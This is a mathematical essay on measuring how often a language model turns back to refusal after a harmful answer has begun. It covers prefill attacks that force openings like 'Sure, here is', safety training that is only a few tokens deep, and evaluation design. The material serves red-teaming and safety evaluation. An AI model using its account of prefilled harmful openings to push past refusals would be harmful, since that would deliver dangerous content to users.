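# Estimating whether a language model will return to refusal after it starts a harmful answer: what first-passage models can tell us

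## The question and the mathematics it needs

A large language model sometimes starts to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. After writing "Sure, here is", it may go on to supply what the user asked for, or it may turn back after a few words or a few paragraphs and say that it cannot help. Nobody can tell from those three words which will happen, but each outcome has a probability. Mathematicians have long studied such probabilities in first-passage theory, which deals with how long a random process takes to reach some condition and which of several conditions it reaches first.

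When a language model starts a harmful answer, anyone running or testing it would like to know the probability that it will return to refusal before the answer ends. Whether first-passage theory can provide that probability depends first on how the model generates text.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the prefix, which is the user's prompt plus the answer so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives each word a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then draws one token at random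 according to these probabilities and adds it to the prefix, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

The model draws each token at random, so it makes sense to ask how probable it is that the model will turn back to refusal. Under plain sampling, it "could also generate any token, just with smaller chances" (Jurafsky and Martin). A refusal after "Sure, here is" is therefore always possible, and so is a compliant opening, however rare training has made it.

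Those chances depend partly on a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a low temperature favors the tokens that were already likely. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Close to zero, the model picks the top token every time and writes the same answer whenever it starts from the same prefix, so the chance of turning back from that prefix is either 0 or 1. Some other common settings discard the least likely tokens, which can make a refusal impossible at a given step. Any figure for the chance of turning back therefore applies only to a model with particular sampling settings.

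The model may have sampled the words "Sure, here is" itself, or someone else may have written them and left the model to continue. The generation loop is the same in both cases, because the model computes the probabilities of the next token from the prefix it receives.

### What refusal training changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. Jurafsky and Martin show such a pair for a user who asks how to embezzle money. The preferred answer points out that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, and the rejected one starts explaining how to fake expense reports. Training on many such pairs makes refusals more probable and compliant answers less so. It changes the same next-token probabilities from which the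 program draws, and no separate mechanism blocks an answer.

Refusals from this training tend to open with stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) lists "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" among them, and finds that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Newer training can blur the line between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method behind OpenAI's GPT-5 that penalizes unsafe output according to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give. A model trained this way may turn back from a harmful answer without ever writing "I cannot", by steering toward a safe alternative or leaving out the details that would make the answer usable. Any estimate of how often models turn back needs a rule for recognizing when they do, and a search for stock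 phrases would miss these cases.

A model that has started a harmful answer tends to continue it because the model learned from text that mostly goes on as it began. Each compliant word makes further compliant words more probable. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this tendency autoregressive consistency in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. The same tendency keeps a model refusing once it has started to refuse.

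Models can still return to refusal after they start a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had begun to give dangerous instructions. The researchers studied the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. They found that features for grammar and self-consistency kept pushing the model to finish its sentence, even though it had already detected that the request was dangerous. It refused only in the next sentence, which began "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". This is a single answer from an older model, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. But it suggests that the chance of turning back may be low in the middle of a sentence and rise sharply when the sentence ends.

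### States, endings and waiting times

A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, where you go next depends on your current square and the roll of the dice, not on how you reached that square. The state is whatever description of the present we choose to use, and that choice can determine whether the process is a Markov chain. Blackjack is not a Markov chain if the state is just the cards on the table, because the cards already gone from the deck affect what can come next.

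Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the whole prefix, because the model computes the next-token probabilities from the prefix alone. The number of possible prefixes is too large to work with directly, so it is useful to define a reduced chain in which each state stands for a large group of prefixes, such as those where the model is still complying. This grouping discards information that may affect what comes next, so one has to test whether the reduced chain still behaves like a Markov chain.

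An absorbing state is one that a Markov chain never leaves after entering it. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* uses the old example of a drunkard wandering along a street with five corners, numbered 0 to 4, with home at corner 0 and a bar at corner 4. At each corner in between, the drunkard goes left or right with equal chance. Home and the bar are absorbing states because the drunkard stays at whichever one he reaches first.

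The hitting time, or first-passage time, is the number of steps until the process first enters a given state or set of states. For the drunkard, it could be the number of blocks walked before reaching either end. This averages four blocks from the middle corner and three from the corners on either side of it. The probability of finishing at a particular end is a separate quantity. Someone who starts one block from home ends up there with probability 3/4 and in the bar with probability 1/4.

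A hazard is the chance that an event happens at the next step, given that it has not happened yet. For example, it could be the chance that a light bulb still working this morning fails today. Hazards can change. A drunkard's hazard of getting home is one half when he is next to home and zero when he is at the middle corner. For a language model, the hazard of interest is the chance that it turns back at the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal becomes rarer the more of a harmful answer is already there.

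The mixing time is the number of steps after which a chain's position barely depends on where it started. Card shuffling is the standard example. After enough shuffles, you can no longer tell from the order of the deck how it was stacked. Mixing time is easy to confuse with hitting time because both count steps, but hitting time is the number of steps the chain takes to first reach a given target.

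### A chain with two endings

We can model the answer that began "Sure, here is" with three states. The answer is still complying, has turned to refusal (recovery), or has ended without refusing (completion). We treat recovery and completion as absorbing. At each step, an answer that is still complying moves to recovery with probability 0.02, moves to completion with probability 0.08, and keeps complying with probability 0.90. The numbers are arbitrary, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

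The recovery probability is the chance that recovery comes before completion. Call it *h*. The model can recover at the very next step, with probability 0.02. Or it can go on complying, with probability 0.90, and then it stands exactly where it stood before, with the same chance *h* still ahead of it. So

*h* = 0.02 + 0.90 × *h*

and therefore 0.10 × *h* = 0.02, which gives *h* = 0.20. The shortcut is to divide the chance of recovery by the chance of any ending:

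0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20%

The 0.90 drops out because a step that continues the answer delays the ending without favoring either outcome. It does affect how long the answer takes to end. Each step has a 0.10 chance of ending the answer, so the average number of steps is 1 / 0.10 = 10. After ten steps, about 13% of answers have recovered, 52% have run to completion, and 35% are still going.

The recovery hazard in this chain is 2% at every step, but the recovery probability is 20%, because the model gets another chance to recover at each step until the answer ends. Mistaking the hazard for this probability would underestimate recovery by a factor of ten. The constant hazard is a simplification. If refusal becomes rarer as the answer grows, later steps offer a smaller chance of recovery than early ones.

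### Three questions that sound alike

"Will the model recover?" can mean at least three things, and the two-ending chain gives a different answer to each.

One reading of the question is whether the model will *ever* recover, given unlimited room to write. If completion is removed from the chain and the recovery hazard stays at 0.02 per step, the chance that the model has recovered is 64% after 50 steps and 87% after 100, and it approaches certainty as the text grows. So "this model always recovers in the end" and "this model recovers one time in five" can both be true of the same hazard, depending on whether the answer can end first. Eventual recovery also depends on the hazard not falling too quickly. If it started at 0.02 and halved at every step, the chance of ever recovering would stay below 4% however long the text became. LibreTexts proves that an absorbing chain is certain to reach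 some absorbing state eventually, but this doesn't guarantee recovery when completion is also an absorbing state.

A second reading of the question is whether the model will recover *before the answer ends*. The probability that it does is the recovery probability, which is 20% in the example. A developer could raise it by making the model more inclined to turn back. It would also rise if answers took longer to finish, even if the model's readiness to refuse stayed the same.

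The third reading of the question is *how much harmful text the model writes before it returns to refusal*. Two chains can have the same recovery probability but differ widely in this amount, as the first two rows below show.

| Recovery, per step | Completion, per step | Recovery probability | Average steps until an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.002 | 0.008 | 20% | 100 |
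| 0.02 | 0.002 | 91% | 45 |

The last row has by far the highest recovery probability of the three, but its average answer goes on more than four times as long as the first row's before anything stops it. The averages are the same if we count only the answers that recover, because in a chain this simple the length of an answer is independent of how it ends.

The second and third questions are the ones that matter in practice, because real answers have limited length. What would happen in endless text is of little use to anyone deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. The recovery probability helps estimate how likely the user is to receive a finished harmful answer. The amount of text produced before recovery matters because chatbots commonly display words as they produce them, so a later refusal comes too late to keep the user from seeing them. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar worry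 about separate programs that check an answer only once it is complete, since the harmful content may already have reached its reader by then.

The number of steps is only a rough measure of that content, because forty tokens of preamble may be harmless, while ten tokens may contain the one detail the user was missing. Answering the third question therefore requires deciding what to count and where in the text to start counting.

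## Defining the starting text, the possible endings and the clock

Two testers can study the same model and correctly calculate very different recovery probabilities. One may start from harmful text that another model wrote, while the other starts from text the tested model wrote. They may also differ on which answers to include, what counts as a refusal, or how often to check for one. Testers have to settle these points before calculating a recovery probability.

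### Who wrote the harmful text

A harmful prefix is the opening text of an answer that has begun to comply with a harmful request. It is self-generated if the model sampled the text itself, and forced if someone else wrote it and had the model continue it.

Testers often use forced prefixes because well-trained models seldom write long harmful answers. For *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT model to misbehave and collected its harmful answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off at different depths, where depth is the number of answer tokens already written. This gave them a prefix of any length for any request, but the models under test wrote none of the text.

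A prefix gives the same recovery probability whether the model generated it or a tester forced it, but the two methods usually produce different sets of prefixes. Suppose that a model recovers from 40% of hesitant harmful openings and 5% of enthusiastic ones. If half of the harmful openings it generates are hesitant and half are enthusiastic, it recovers from 22.5% of them. A tester who forces only enthusiastic prefixes would measure 5%.

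Models also respond differently to text unlike their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favors a few. Entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued other text, although the smallest models showed almost no gap. A model may therefore be less likely to abandon a harmful answer that it started itself, and forced prefixes would then overstate recovery. This is a guess because the experiments used ordinary prompts, and low entropy could equally favor a refusal if refusing were already the most likely continuation.

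*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines how models react to inserted text. The researchers mostly used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the option it normally rejects. When the text was inserted as reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. In another test, the model was shown inserted transcripts of seriously misaligned behavior and denied writing 88% of them when asked. A model that abandons an inserted answer because it looks foreign might not abandon one it wrote itself, so a developer who relies on forced prefixes could overestimate the model's safety. But the researchers had no self-generated misaligned transcripts for comparison, because these are hard to obtain.

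*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recover from unsafe reasoning and tested them on adversarial prompts. For Qwen3-8B, training on fixed prefixes from outside the model gave a safety score of 80.2%, slightly below the 82.8% from ordinary reinforcement learning, while training on the model's own unsafe reasoning gave 95.1%. For a model based on Llama, however, the two kinds of training gave similar scores, 93.0% and 94.6% respectively. These results are indirect evidence that skill at recovering from one kind of prefix sometimes carries over to the other, but not reliably.

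Self-generated prefixes exist only for requests that the model did not refuse at the start, so they overrepresent the requests it is most likely to answer. It is best to report the two kinds of prefix separately and to say which requests they came from.

### How the answer can end

The chain with two endings left out several things that can happen to a real answer:

- The model turns to refusal, which is recovery.
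- The model finishes the harmful answer.
- The answer drifts into something harmless, such as vague generalities or another topic, without a refusal.
- The answer reaches the length limit.
- Something outside the model, such as a safety filter, stops the answer.

Every ending on this list except recovery counts as completion, but a finished set of instructions is worse than harmless rambling. These are competing endings, because whichever comes first rules out the others.

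Ignoring a competing ending can greatly inflate the estimated chance of recovery. In the earlier chain, the recovery probability was 20%, but removing completion raised the chance of recovery within 50 steps to 64%. A tester would get the same 64% by treating finished harmful answers like patients who leave a study and may still get better, even though a finished answer can no longer recover.

Answers that are stopped from outside may differ from those that run to their end. In *A Hidden Absorbing Semi-Markov Model for Informatively Censored Temporal Data*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2016) studied hospital patients whose records end when they go to intensive care or go home. Either ending reveals something about the patient's condition, so their model treats both as absorbing states. A safety filter likewise tends to stop the answers that look most harmful. If those answers were also the least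 likely to return to refusal, excluding them would make the estimated rate of return too high.

Counting a filter's stop as recovery is also a mistake, because the model did not return to refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety filters blocked 2% of 3,200 harmful requests sent to 16 models. Even this small share could matter when the recovery probability is only a few percent.

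The length limit can make the estimated recovery probability too high or too low. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) capped answers at 128 tokens, which suited its study of how temperature affects refusals. But if harmful answers typically run to 600 tokens and most recoveries come within the first 100, almost every answer that ends before a 128-token cap will be a refusal. A tester who dropped the unfinished answers would then find a recovery probability close to 100%. Counting them as failures would understate recovery, because some would have returned to refusal later. Testers should report the share of answers that reached the limit as a separate figure.

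Benchmarks also differ in how they classify harmless drift. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) labels an answer "refused" if it redirects the user, but "unclear" if it is off topic or gibberish. A tester who gives drift its own category can still add the drift and recovery counts together later to find how often answers ended safely.

### What counts as a refusal

The easiest way to detect a refusal is to search for stock phrases. *CompOrca* (2026) reports that most work still uses a list of thirteen phrases from 2023. Other options are a classifier trained to spot refusals, a general language model given written instructions (often called a judge), and human readers.

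*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared some of these methods on answers to 450 prompts. A classifier called WildGuard agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. Pairs of human readers agreed between 89.7% and 95.3% of the time, so the classifier did about as well as another person on this test.

A judge model's labels can match human labels on most responses and still be biased toward refusal, which inflates estimates of recovery. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators reread 500 responses that a small judge model had labeled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. That paper was about cultural knowledge, not harmful requests, but *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found the same tendency in a pair of stronger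 judges. In seven of their eight disagreements with a human reader, the judges reported a refusal or partial refusal where the human saw compliance.

Many of the hard cases are answers that both refuse and comply. How common they are varies widely:

- Li and colleagues classed 4% of answers to harmful requests as partial compliance, alongside 17% that complied fully.
- *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports partial refusals in 9.6% of 500 hand-labeled samples. The annotators' agreement rate for that category was only 48.57%, against 97.21% for clear refusals.
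- *UpSafe°C* (2025) gives rates between 0.2% and 9.7% for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, depending on the benchmark and the training method.
- *RefusalBench* (2026) identifies a pattern of partial compliance in nine of 18 frontier models on biology prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

We cannot tell from these figures how often a model relapses after refusing. The labels generally do not record which part came first, so an apology followed by instructions can fall in the same category as instructions that break off. The models also wrote their answers from scratch rather than continuing a harmful prefix. Howard and colleagues did look at the order, and found that only 4.3% of the refusals their phrase-based detector missed started by complying and declined later. Their 128-token cap would have hidden any refusal after that point.

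Some answers apologize and then comply, so refusal is not truly absorbing, although the calculation with a small absorbing chain will assume that it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal in mixed answers as only an intermediate signal and scores the harmful content separately. A simple fix when measuring recovery is to count a refusal only if the next *m* tokens stay safe. If 20% of answers contain a refusal phrase but a quarter of those return to the harmful task within *m* tokens, the recovery probability is 15%.

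If *m* is only 10, the rule would accept "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" before the model could add "However, for educational purposes". But a very large *m* requires generating much more text, and some answers will reach the length limit before the tester can confirm the refusal. If an answer ends naturally before *m* tokens, it makes sense to count it as recovered if everything after the refusal was safe. The tester should fix *m* in advance and check whether doubling it changes the result much.

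A model can also be trained to mark its own recovery with a token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a reset token when an answer became unsafe and then start again. The text after a reset was almost always safe, so relapses were rare. But the models sometimes reset after harmless text too, and those resets don't count as recoveries.

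### Which clock to use

A tester can time recovery in tokens, sentences or larger blocks. Tokens give the most precise timing, but models divide text differently, so 100 tokens from one model may hold more words than 100 from another. Sentences may be a better unit if models tend to return to refusal at the end of a sentence, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did in Anthropic's example. Larger blocks let the tester run the judge less often.

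Changing the clock changes the hazard but need not change the recovery probability. Grouping the steps of the earlier chain into blocks of five raises the chance of recovery from 2% per step to 8.2% per block, and the chance of completion from 8% to 32.8%. The recovery probability is still 8.2 / (8.2 + 32.8) = 20%. A hazard can therefore be interpreted only with its unit. Blocks can also hide the order of events, since a model may refuse and relapse within a single block.

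Many models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, and this reasoning needs a separate clock. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang et al.) defines the recovery rate as the share of unsafe reasoning traces that lead to a safe final answer, so the visible answer in a recovery may contain nothing harmful. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens and then refuses in its first visible sentence, using one clock for both would make this look like a very late recovery, even though the user saw an immediate refusal.

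### How small judging errors add up

Frequent checks give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a judge wrongly reports a refusal in 1% of checks, and the tester counts an answer as recovered if any check reports one. With 20 checks, the chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

So the judge would wrongly report a recovery in 18% of answers that never returned to refusal. If the true recovery probability were 10%, the tester would report about 26%, even if the judge detected every real refusal. Twenty checks is a realistic number, since in *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues checked some answers every 25 tokens, which comes to 20 checks in a 500-token answer.

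This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If the judge mislabeled the same 1% of answers at every check, only 1% would show false recovery. Real judges probably fall somewhere in between, because they consistently misread some wording and make other errors at random. For *CompOrca*, one judge labeled each of 4.2 million training examples five times. It gave inconsistent labels to 3.97% of them, about three times as many as it labeled noncompliant all five times.

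One remedy is to require two reports of refusal in a row. If the judge's errors are independent from one check to the next, this reduces false recoveries from 18% to about 0.2%, but it can miss a refusal that appears in only one check. *Self-ReSET* similarly requires two consecutive unsafe labels before it flags a reasoning trace. A tester should also run the full schedule of checks on answers that people have confirmed never refuse, and report how many the judge wrongly counts as recovered.

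### What to report with a recovery probability

- **Model:** the version, the sampling settings and whether hidden reasoning was on.
- **Starting text:** forced or self-generated, who or what wrote it, which requests it answers and its depth.
- **Endings:** the share of answers that reached each one, adding up to 100%, and the length limit.
- **Refusal rule:** the detection method, its agreement with human readers and the value of *m*.
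- **Clock:** the unit, where counting starts and how often the judge checks.
- **Judge error:** the share of whole answers with a false recovery under the same schedule of checks.

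## Why mixing and return times of the exact chain say little about one answer

Text generation is a Markov chain on whole prefixes. Mathematicians have results on how quickly such chains mix, how often they return to a given set of states, and how these two quantities are related. But these results describe the long-run behavior of a chain that runs forever, and most answers end after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so the results are of little help in predicting how soon a language model will return to refusal.

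### The exact chain

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) worked out this chain in detail in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Their model has a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens, the most text it can read at once. Each state is a text of one to *K* tokens. There are about *T^K* states, because with a realistic vocabulary the texts that fill the window far outnumber the shorter ones.

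The chain moves by a simple rule:

- If the text is shorter than *K* tokens, the next state is the same text with one token added.
- If the text already fills the window, the oldest token drops out and the new one goes on the end.

A move that adds a token has the probability the model gives that token, and all other moves have probability zero. With two possible tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, the chain has 14 states. The text 01 can become 010 or 011. The window 011 is full, so it drops its first token when a new one is added and becomes 110 or 111.

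The equivalence is exact, but the whole chain is too large to write down. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the chain for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 10^9,632 possible moves, far more than the 5 × 10^11 or so tokens the model was trained on.

### What the chain settles into

Text shorter than *K* tokens can only grow, so the chain leaves every such state and never returns to it. The chain can get from any full window to any other in exactly *K* steps, because *K* new tokens replace everything in the window and softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

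The chain therefore has exactly one stationary distribution, which is a list of probabilities, one for each state, that stays the same when the chain takes another step. Whatever the prompt, the chain's probabilities approach this list. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) explains what this means in practice for simpler models that look back a fixed number of tokens. As such a model generates one endless text, the share of steps in each context approaches that context's stationary probability.

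The stationary distribution is the same for every prompt, so a model that wrote forever would produce the same long-run share of refusals whether the user had asked for a soup recipe or for instructions for making nerve gas. But the recovery probability depends on which harmful prefix the model starts from, and once the chain has mixed, its distribution no longer depends on that prefix.

### How fast it gets there

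Zekri and colleagues also prove a limit on how long this forgetting can take. Let P_n(i, j) be the chance that the chain is in window *j* after *n* tokens if it started from text *i*, and let π(j) be the stationary probability of *j*. Then, once *n* is at least *K*,

|P_n(i, j) − π(j)| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(floor(n/K) − 1)

Here floor(n/K) is *n*/*K* rounded down, and ε is the smallest chance of getting from any one full window to any other in exactly *K* tokens.

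The formula comes from comparing the starting window that gives the highest chance of ending in *j* with the one that gives the lowest. Wherever the chain is now, it has at least a chance ε of being at each of these two windows *K* tokens later. So every *K* tokens, the highest chance falls by at least ε times the gap between the two chances, and the lowest rises by at least as much, which shrinks the gap to at most 1 − 2ε of its former size. The "− 1" in the exponent allows *K* tokens for a short prompt to fill the window.

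The same argument works for a set of windows, such as all those containing a refusal. If the bound were small after a few hundred tokens, it would be very useful.

Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on a string of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. The model had *T* = 2 and *K* = 3. It took about 300 steps to converge to its stationary distribution at a temperature of 1, and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps. At that temperature, the chain hardly ever leaves the pattern it is in, and ε is close to zero.

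### The bound at real size

From any full window, the chances of reaching each of the *T^K* full windows in *K* steps add up to 1. The smallest of these chances can't be larger than their average, so ε is at most 1/*T^K*.

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000. Then *T^K* is about 10^4,699, and ε is at most 10^−4,699. A common standard for calling a chain mixed is that the remaining gap is no more than 1/4. To bring the bound down that far, the model would have to write about

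K × ln 4 / (2ε) ≥ 1,000 × 0.69 × 10^4,699

tokens, which is more than 10^4,700. A window of 1,000 tokens is also very small by current standards, and every extra token of window multiplies the figure by at least 50,000.

Zekri and colleagues plot the bound for three full-sized models by setting ε to one in a million. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't have an ε that large if its window holds two or more tokens.

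None of this proves that language models mix slowly, because the formula is an upper bound and the true mixing time may be far below it. For example, a model that picks every token uniformly at random has the largest possible ε, exactly 1/*T^K*, and its window is independent of its starting window after *K* tokens. With *T* = 2 and *K* = 3, this takes three tokens, but the bound stays above 1% until the 54th. With the larger vocabulary and window, it takes 1,000 tokens, but the bound gives more than 10^4,700.

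Measurements on a different kind of model show a similar mismatch. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied models such as BERT, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The researchers repeatedly blanked out a random token and had the model draw a new one. Their theorem guaranteed fast mixing for BERT only at temperatures above 10, but in their experiments, runs that started from different passages began to merge quickly at around 1.5 to 2.

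Sana and colleagues also found slow mixing. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1, a 100-token text that was 90% exclamation marks tended to gain more of them, and the expected time to escape from such a text grows exponentially with its length. A real language model could therefore mix quickly or get stuck for a very long time, and a bound of 10^4,700 tokens is consistent with both.

### A growing text never repeats

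Even a much better bound would not help, because an answer normally ends before the context window is full. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) treats an answer as a prefix that can only get longer, so no prefix can occur twice and the chance of returning to an exact state is zero.

"Returning to refusal" therefore has to mean entering a set of states, not going back to an earlier state. The set contains every prefix in which the answer has turned to refusal under the tester's rule, and the model enters it for the first time when it recovers.

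The possible continuations of a harmful prefix form a tree that branches at every token. Bradley and Vigneaux prove that the probabilities of all the ways a text can end add up to 1. The recovery probability is the part of this total that comes from answers containing a refusal. The tree is too large to add up in full, but a tester can explore part of it or group its prefixes into a few states.

In the exact chain, every text shorter than the window has a stationary probability of zero. If a model has a window of a million tokens, and the prompt and answer together take up 2,000, the stationary distribution gives no weight to any state the chain visits during the conversation.

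This also sets a lower bound on the mixing time, because the chain can't be close to its stationary distribution until the window is full. After a 500-token prompt, filling it takes another 999,500 tokens, even for the model that picks its tokens uniformly at random. So the exact chain's mixing time is long compared with an answer because of the window's length, not because of how firmly the model sticks to a harmful answer.

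### Stop tokens and sampling rules

Zekri and colleagues' chain treats the stop token like any other and continues generating after it. Real generation ends at that token, so a finished text is an absorbing state. As Bradley and Vigneaux note, a chain with an absorbing state is never irreducible, meaning it can't get from every state to every other. Most theorems about long-run behavior require irreducibility.

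Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, prove that text from any transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, ends with probability 1 under plain sampling. The numbers inside a transformer stay within fixed limits however long the text gets, so the chance of a stop token never falls below some fixed positive level. Without that minimum, text can go on forever even if the chance of stopping is always positive. In the paper's example, which uses another kind of network, this chance shrinks so quickly that the text ends only about 70% of the time.

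In the long run, every answer has ended. If we lump all finished texts into one state, the stationary distribution puts a probability of 100% on "finished", which doesn't tell us how the answer ended. If we keep them apart, each finished text has its own stationary distribution, with all the probability on that text, and the one the chain ends up in depends on the prompt and on chance. The probability of ending in a particular kind of finished text is an absorption probability, which has nothing to do with mixing.

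Theoretical work often ignores the stop token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, assumes that a model's output comes from an irreducible chain with a stationary distribution. This simplification can be sensible for studying what happens as outputs get very long, but results that depend on it don't apply to the chance of recovery within one answer.

The proof of the mixing bound also requires every token to be possible at each step, but common sampling rules give some tokens a probability of zero. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. If some full window cannot be reached in *K* steps, then ε = 0 and the bound equals 1 however many tokens the model writes.

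The stationary distribution may then no longer be unique. Suppose that a model writes 0 when the last three digits add up to an even number and 1 when they add up to an odd number, and that it always picks its top token. The eight full windows split into four separate loops:

- 000 repeats forever.
- 111 repeats forever.
- 010 and 101 alternate.
- 001, 011, 110 and 100 follow one another in a circle.

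At temperature zero, the chain stays in whichever loop it starts in, so the effect of the prompt never fades. Above zero, it can leave a loop, but at low temperatures it very rarely does.

Sampling rules can prevent an answer from ever ending. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) constructed a network whose text always ends under plain sampling. Its stop token is always the least likely token, so any rule that drops the least likely token makes the text go on forever. They also trained ordinary recurrent networks, an older architecture, and some outputs ran far beyond the longest text in the training data. In practice, a length limit stops such outputs, but the limit then determines when the answer ends.

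### Mean return times

There is a simple formula for how often a chain comes back to a set of states. Kac's formula, from 1947, applies to an irreducible chain that has settled into its stationary distribution. If the chain is in a set *A* now, the average number of steps until it is next in *A* is

1 / π(A)

where π(A) is the total stationary probability of the set. If refusals made up 2% of an endless text, the mean return time to refusal would be 1/0.02 = 50 tokens.

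The formula gives the return time starting from a refusal token. The next token usually belongs to the same refusal, and this counts as a return after one step. We want to know how long the model takes to reach refusal from the middle of a harmful answer, so we can't conclude from the formula that it will probably refuse within the next 500 tokens.

Two simple chains show how much this matters. In the first, each token belongs to a refusal with probability 0.02, whatever came before it. In the second, refusals come in long runs. At each token, complying text switches to refusal with probability 1/49,000, and refusing text switches back with probability 1/1,000.

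| | Scattered refusals | Refusals in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of refusals | 2% | 2% |
| Mean return time | 50 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Chance that complying text turns to refusal within 500 tokens | over 99.99% | 1% |

In the chain with long runs, 99.9% of returns take a single token and the rest take 49,001 on average. The mean return time is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 49,001 = 50 tokens, even though hardly any return takes close to 50. Neither the long-run share alone nor the mean return time alone is enough to tell whether recovery within 500 tokens is nearly certain or very unlikely.

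Real text is clustered too. E and Zhou (2019), in *A mathematical model for universal semantics*, measured the gaps between repeated words in *Pride and Prejudice*. "Jane" appears 291 times and "than" 282, so their average gaps are nearly the same. The gaps for "than" look like waiting times with a constant hazard. The gaps for "Jane" fit a mixture of short and long gaps, in which about a quarter are long and average seven times the length of the rest, because Austen writes about Jane for a while and then moves on to other things. Refusals should behave more like "Jane", since a model that has started to refuse tends to keep refusing, but this is a guess based on a human novel.

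### Theorems that link mixing to hitting

Kac's formula is about returning to a set, but other theorems directly relate mixing times to the time a chain takes to hit a set from any starting point.

One half of the connection is that a chain that mixes quickly must also hit every large set quickly. Suppose that refusals have a stationary probability of 10%, and that after *t* steps the chain is within 5 percentage points of its stationary distribution wherever it started. Then the chance of being in a refusal after *t* steps is at least 5%. If the chain isn't in a refusal then, the chance is again at least 5% after another *t* steps, and so on, so the mean hitting time is at most 20*t*.

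Peres and Sousi (2011), in *Mixing times are hitting times of large sets*, prove that the converse holds for reversible chains, which in the long run move from any state *x* to any state *y* as often as from *y* to *x*. For any α below one half, they consider every set with a stationary probability of at least α and the mean time to hit it from the worst starting state. The longest of these mean times equals the mixing time up to constant factors that depend only on α. Peres and Sousi measure the mixing time on a "lazy" version of the chain, which stays where it is half the time, because a chain that strictly alternates between two groups of states would otherwise never converge to its stationary distribution.

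Oliveira (2011), in *Mixing and hitting times for finite Markov chains*, independently proved much the same result for continuous-time chains. He also proved a version for irreducible chains that are not reversible, using a weaker kind of mixing measured at a suitably chosen random time instead of a fixed one.

The share α has to stay below one half or the theorems can fail. Oliveira gives a counterexample, which he credits to Peres, with two groups of *n* states each. Every state connects to all the others in its own group, but only one link joins the two groups. Any set with more than half of the stationary probability has members in both groups, so the chain hits it within about *n* steps. But to mix, the chain has to cross the link, which takes about *n*² steps.

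A language model that is writing one answer fails most of the conditions:

| Condition | Which theorem needs it | Does a language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | Both | No. Text only grows until the window is full, and the stop token ends it. |
| Reversible | Peres and Sousi; Oliveira's main theorem | No. The window 001 can become 011, but 011 can't become 001 in one step. |
| Target has a stationary probability of at least α | Both | Nobody knows for refusals in full windows. For refusals in shorter texts it is zero. |

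The irreducibility condition does hold in one special case, when the window is already full, the model ignores stop tokens and every token remains possible. Oliveira's version for chains that are not reversible then applies, and one of its corollaries covers small sets. The mean hitting time of a set *A* is at most

C / π(A) × (the longest mean time to hit any set with a stationary probability of at least 1/3)

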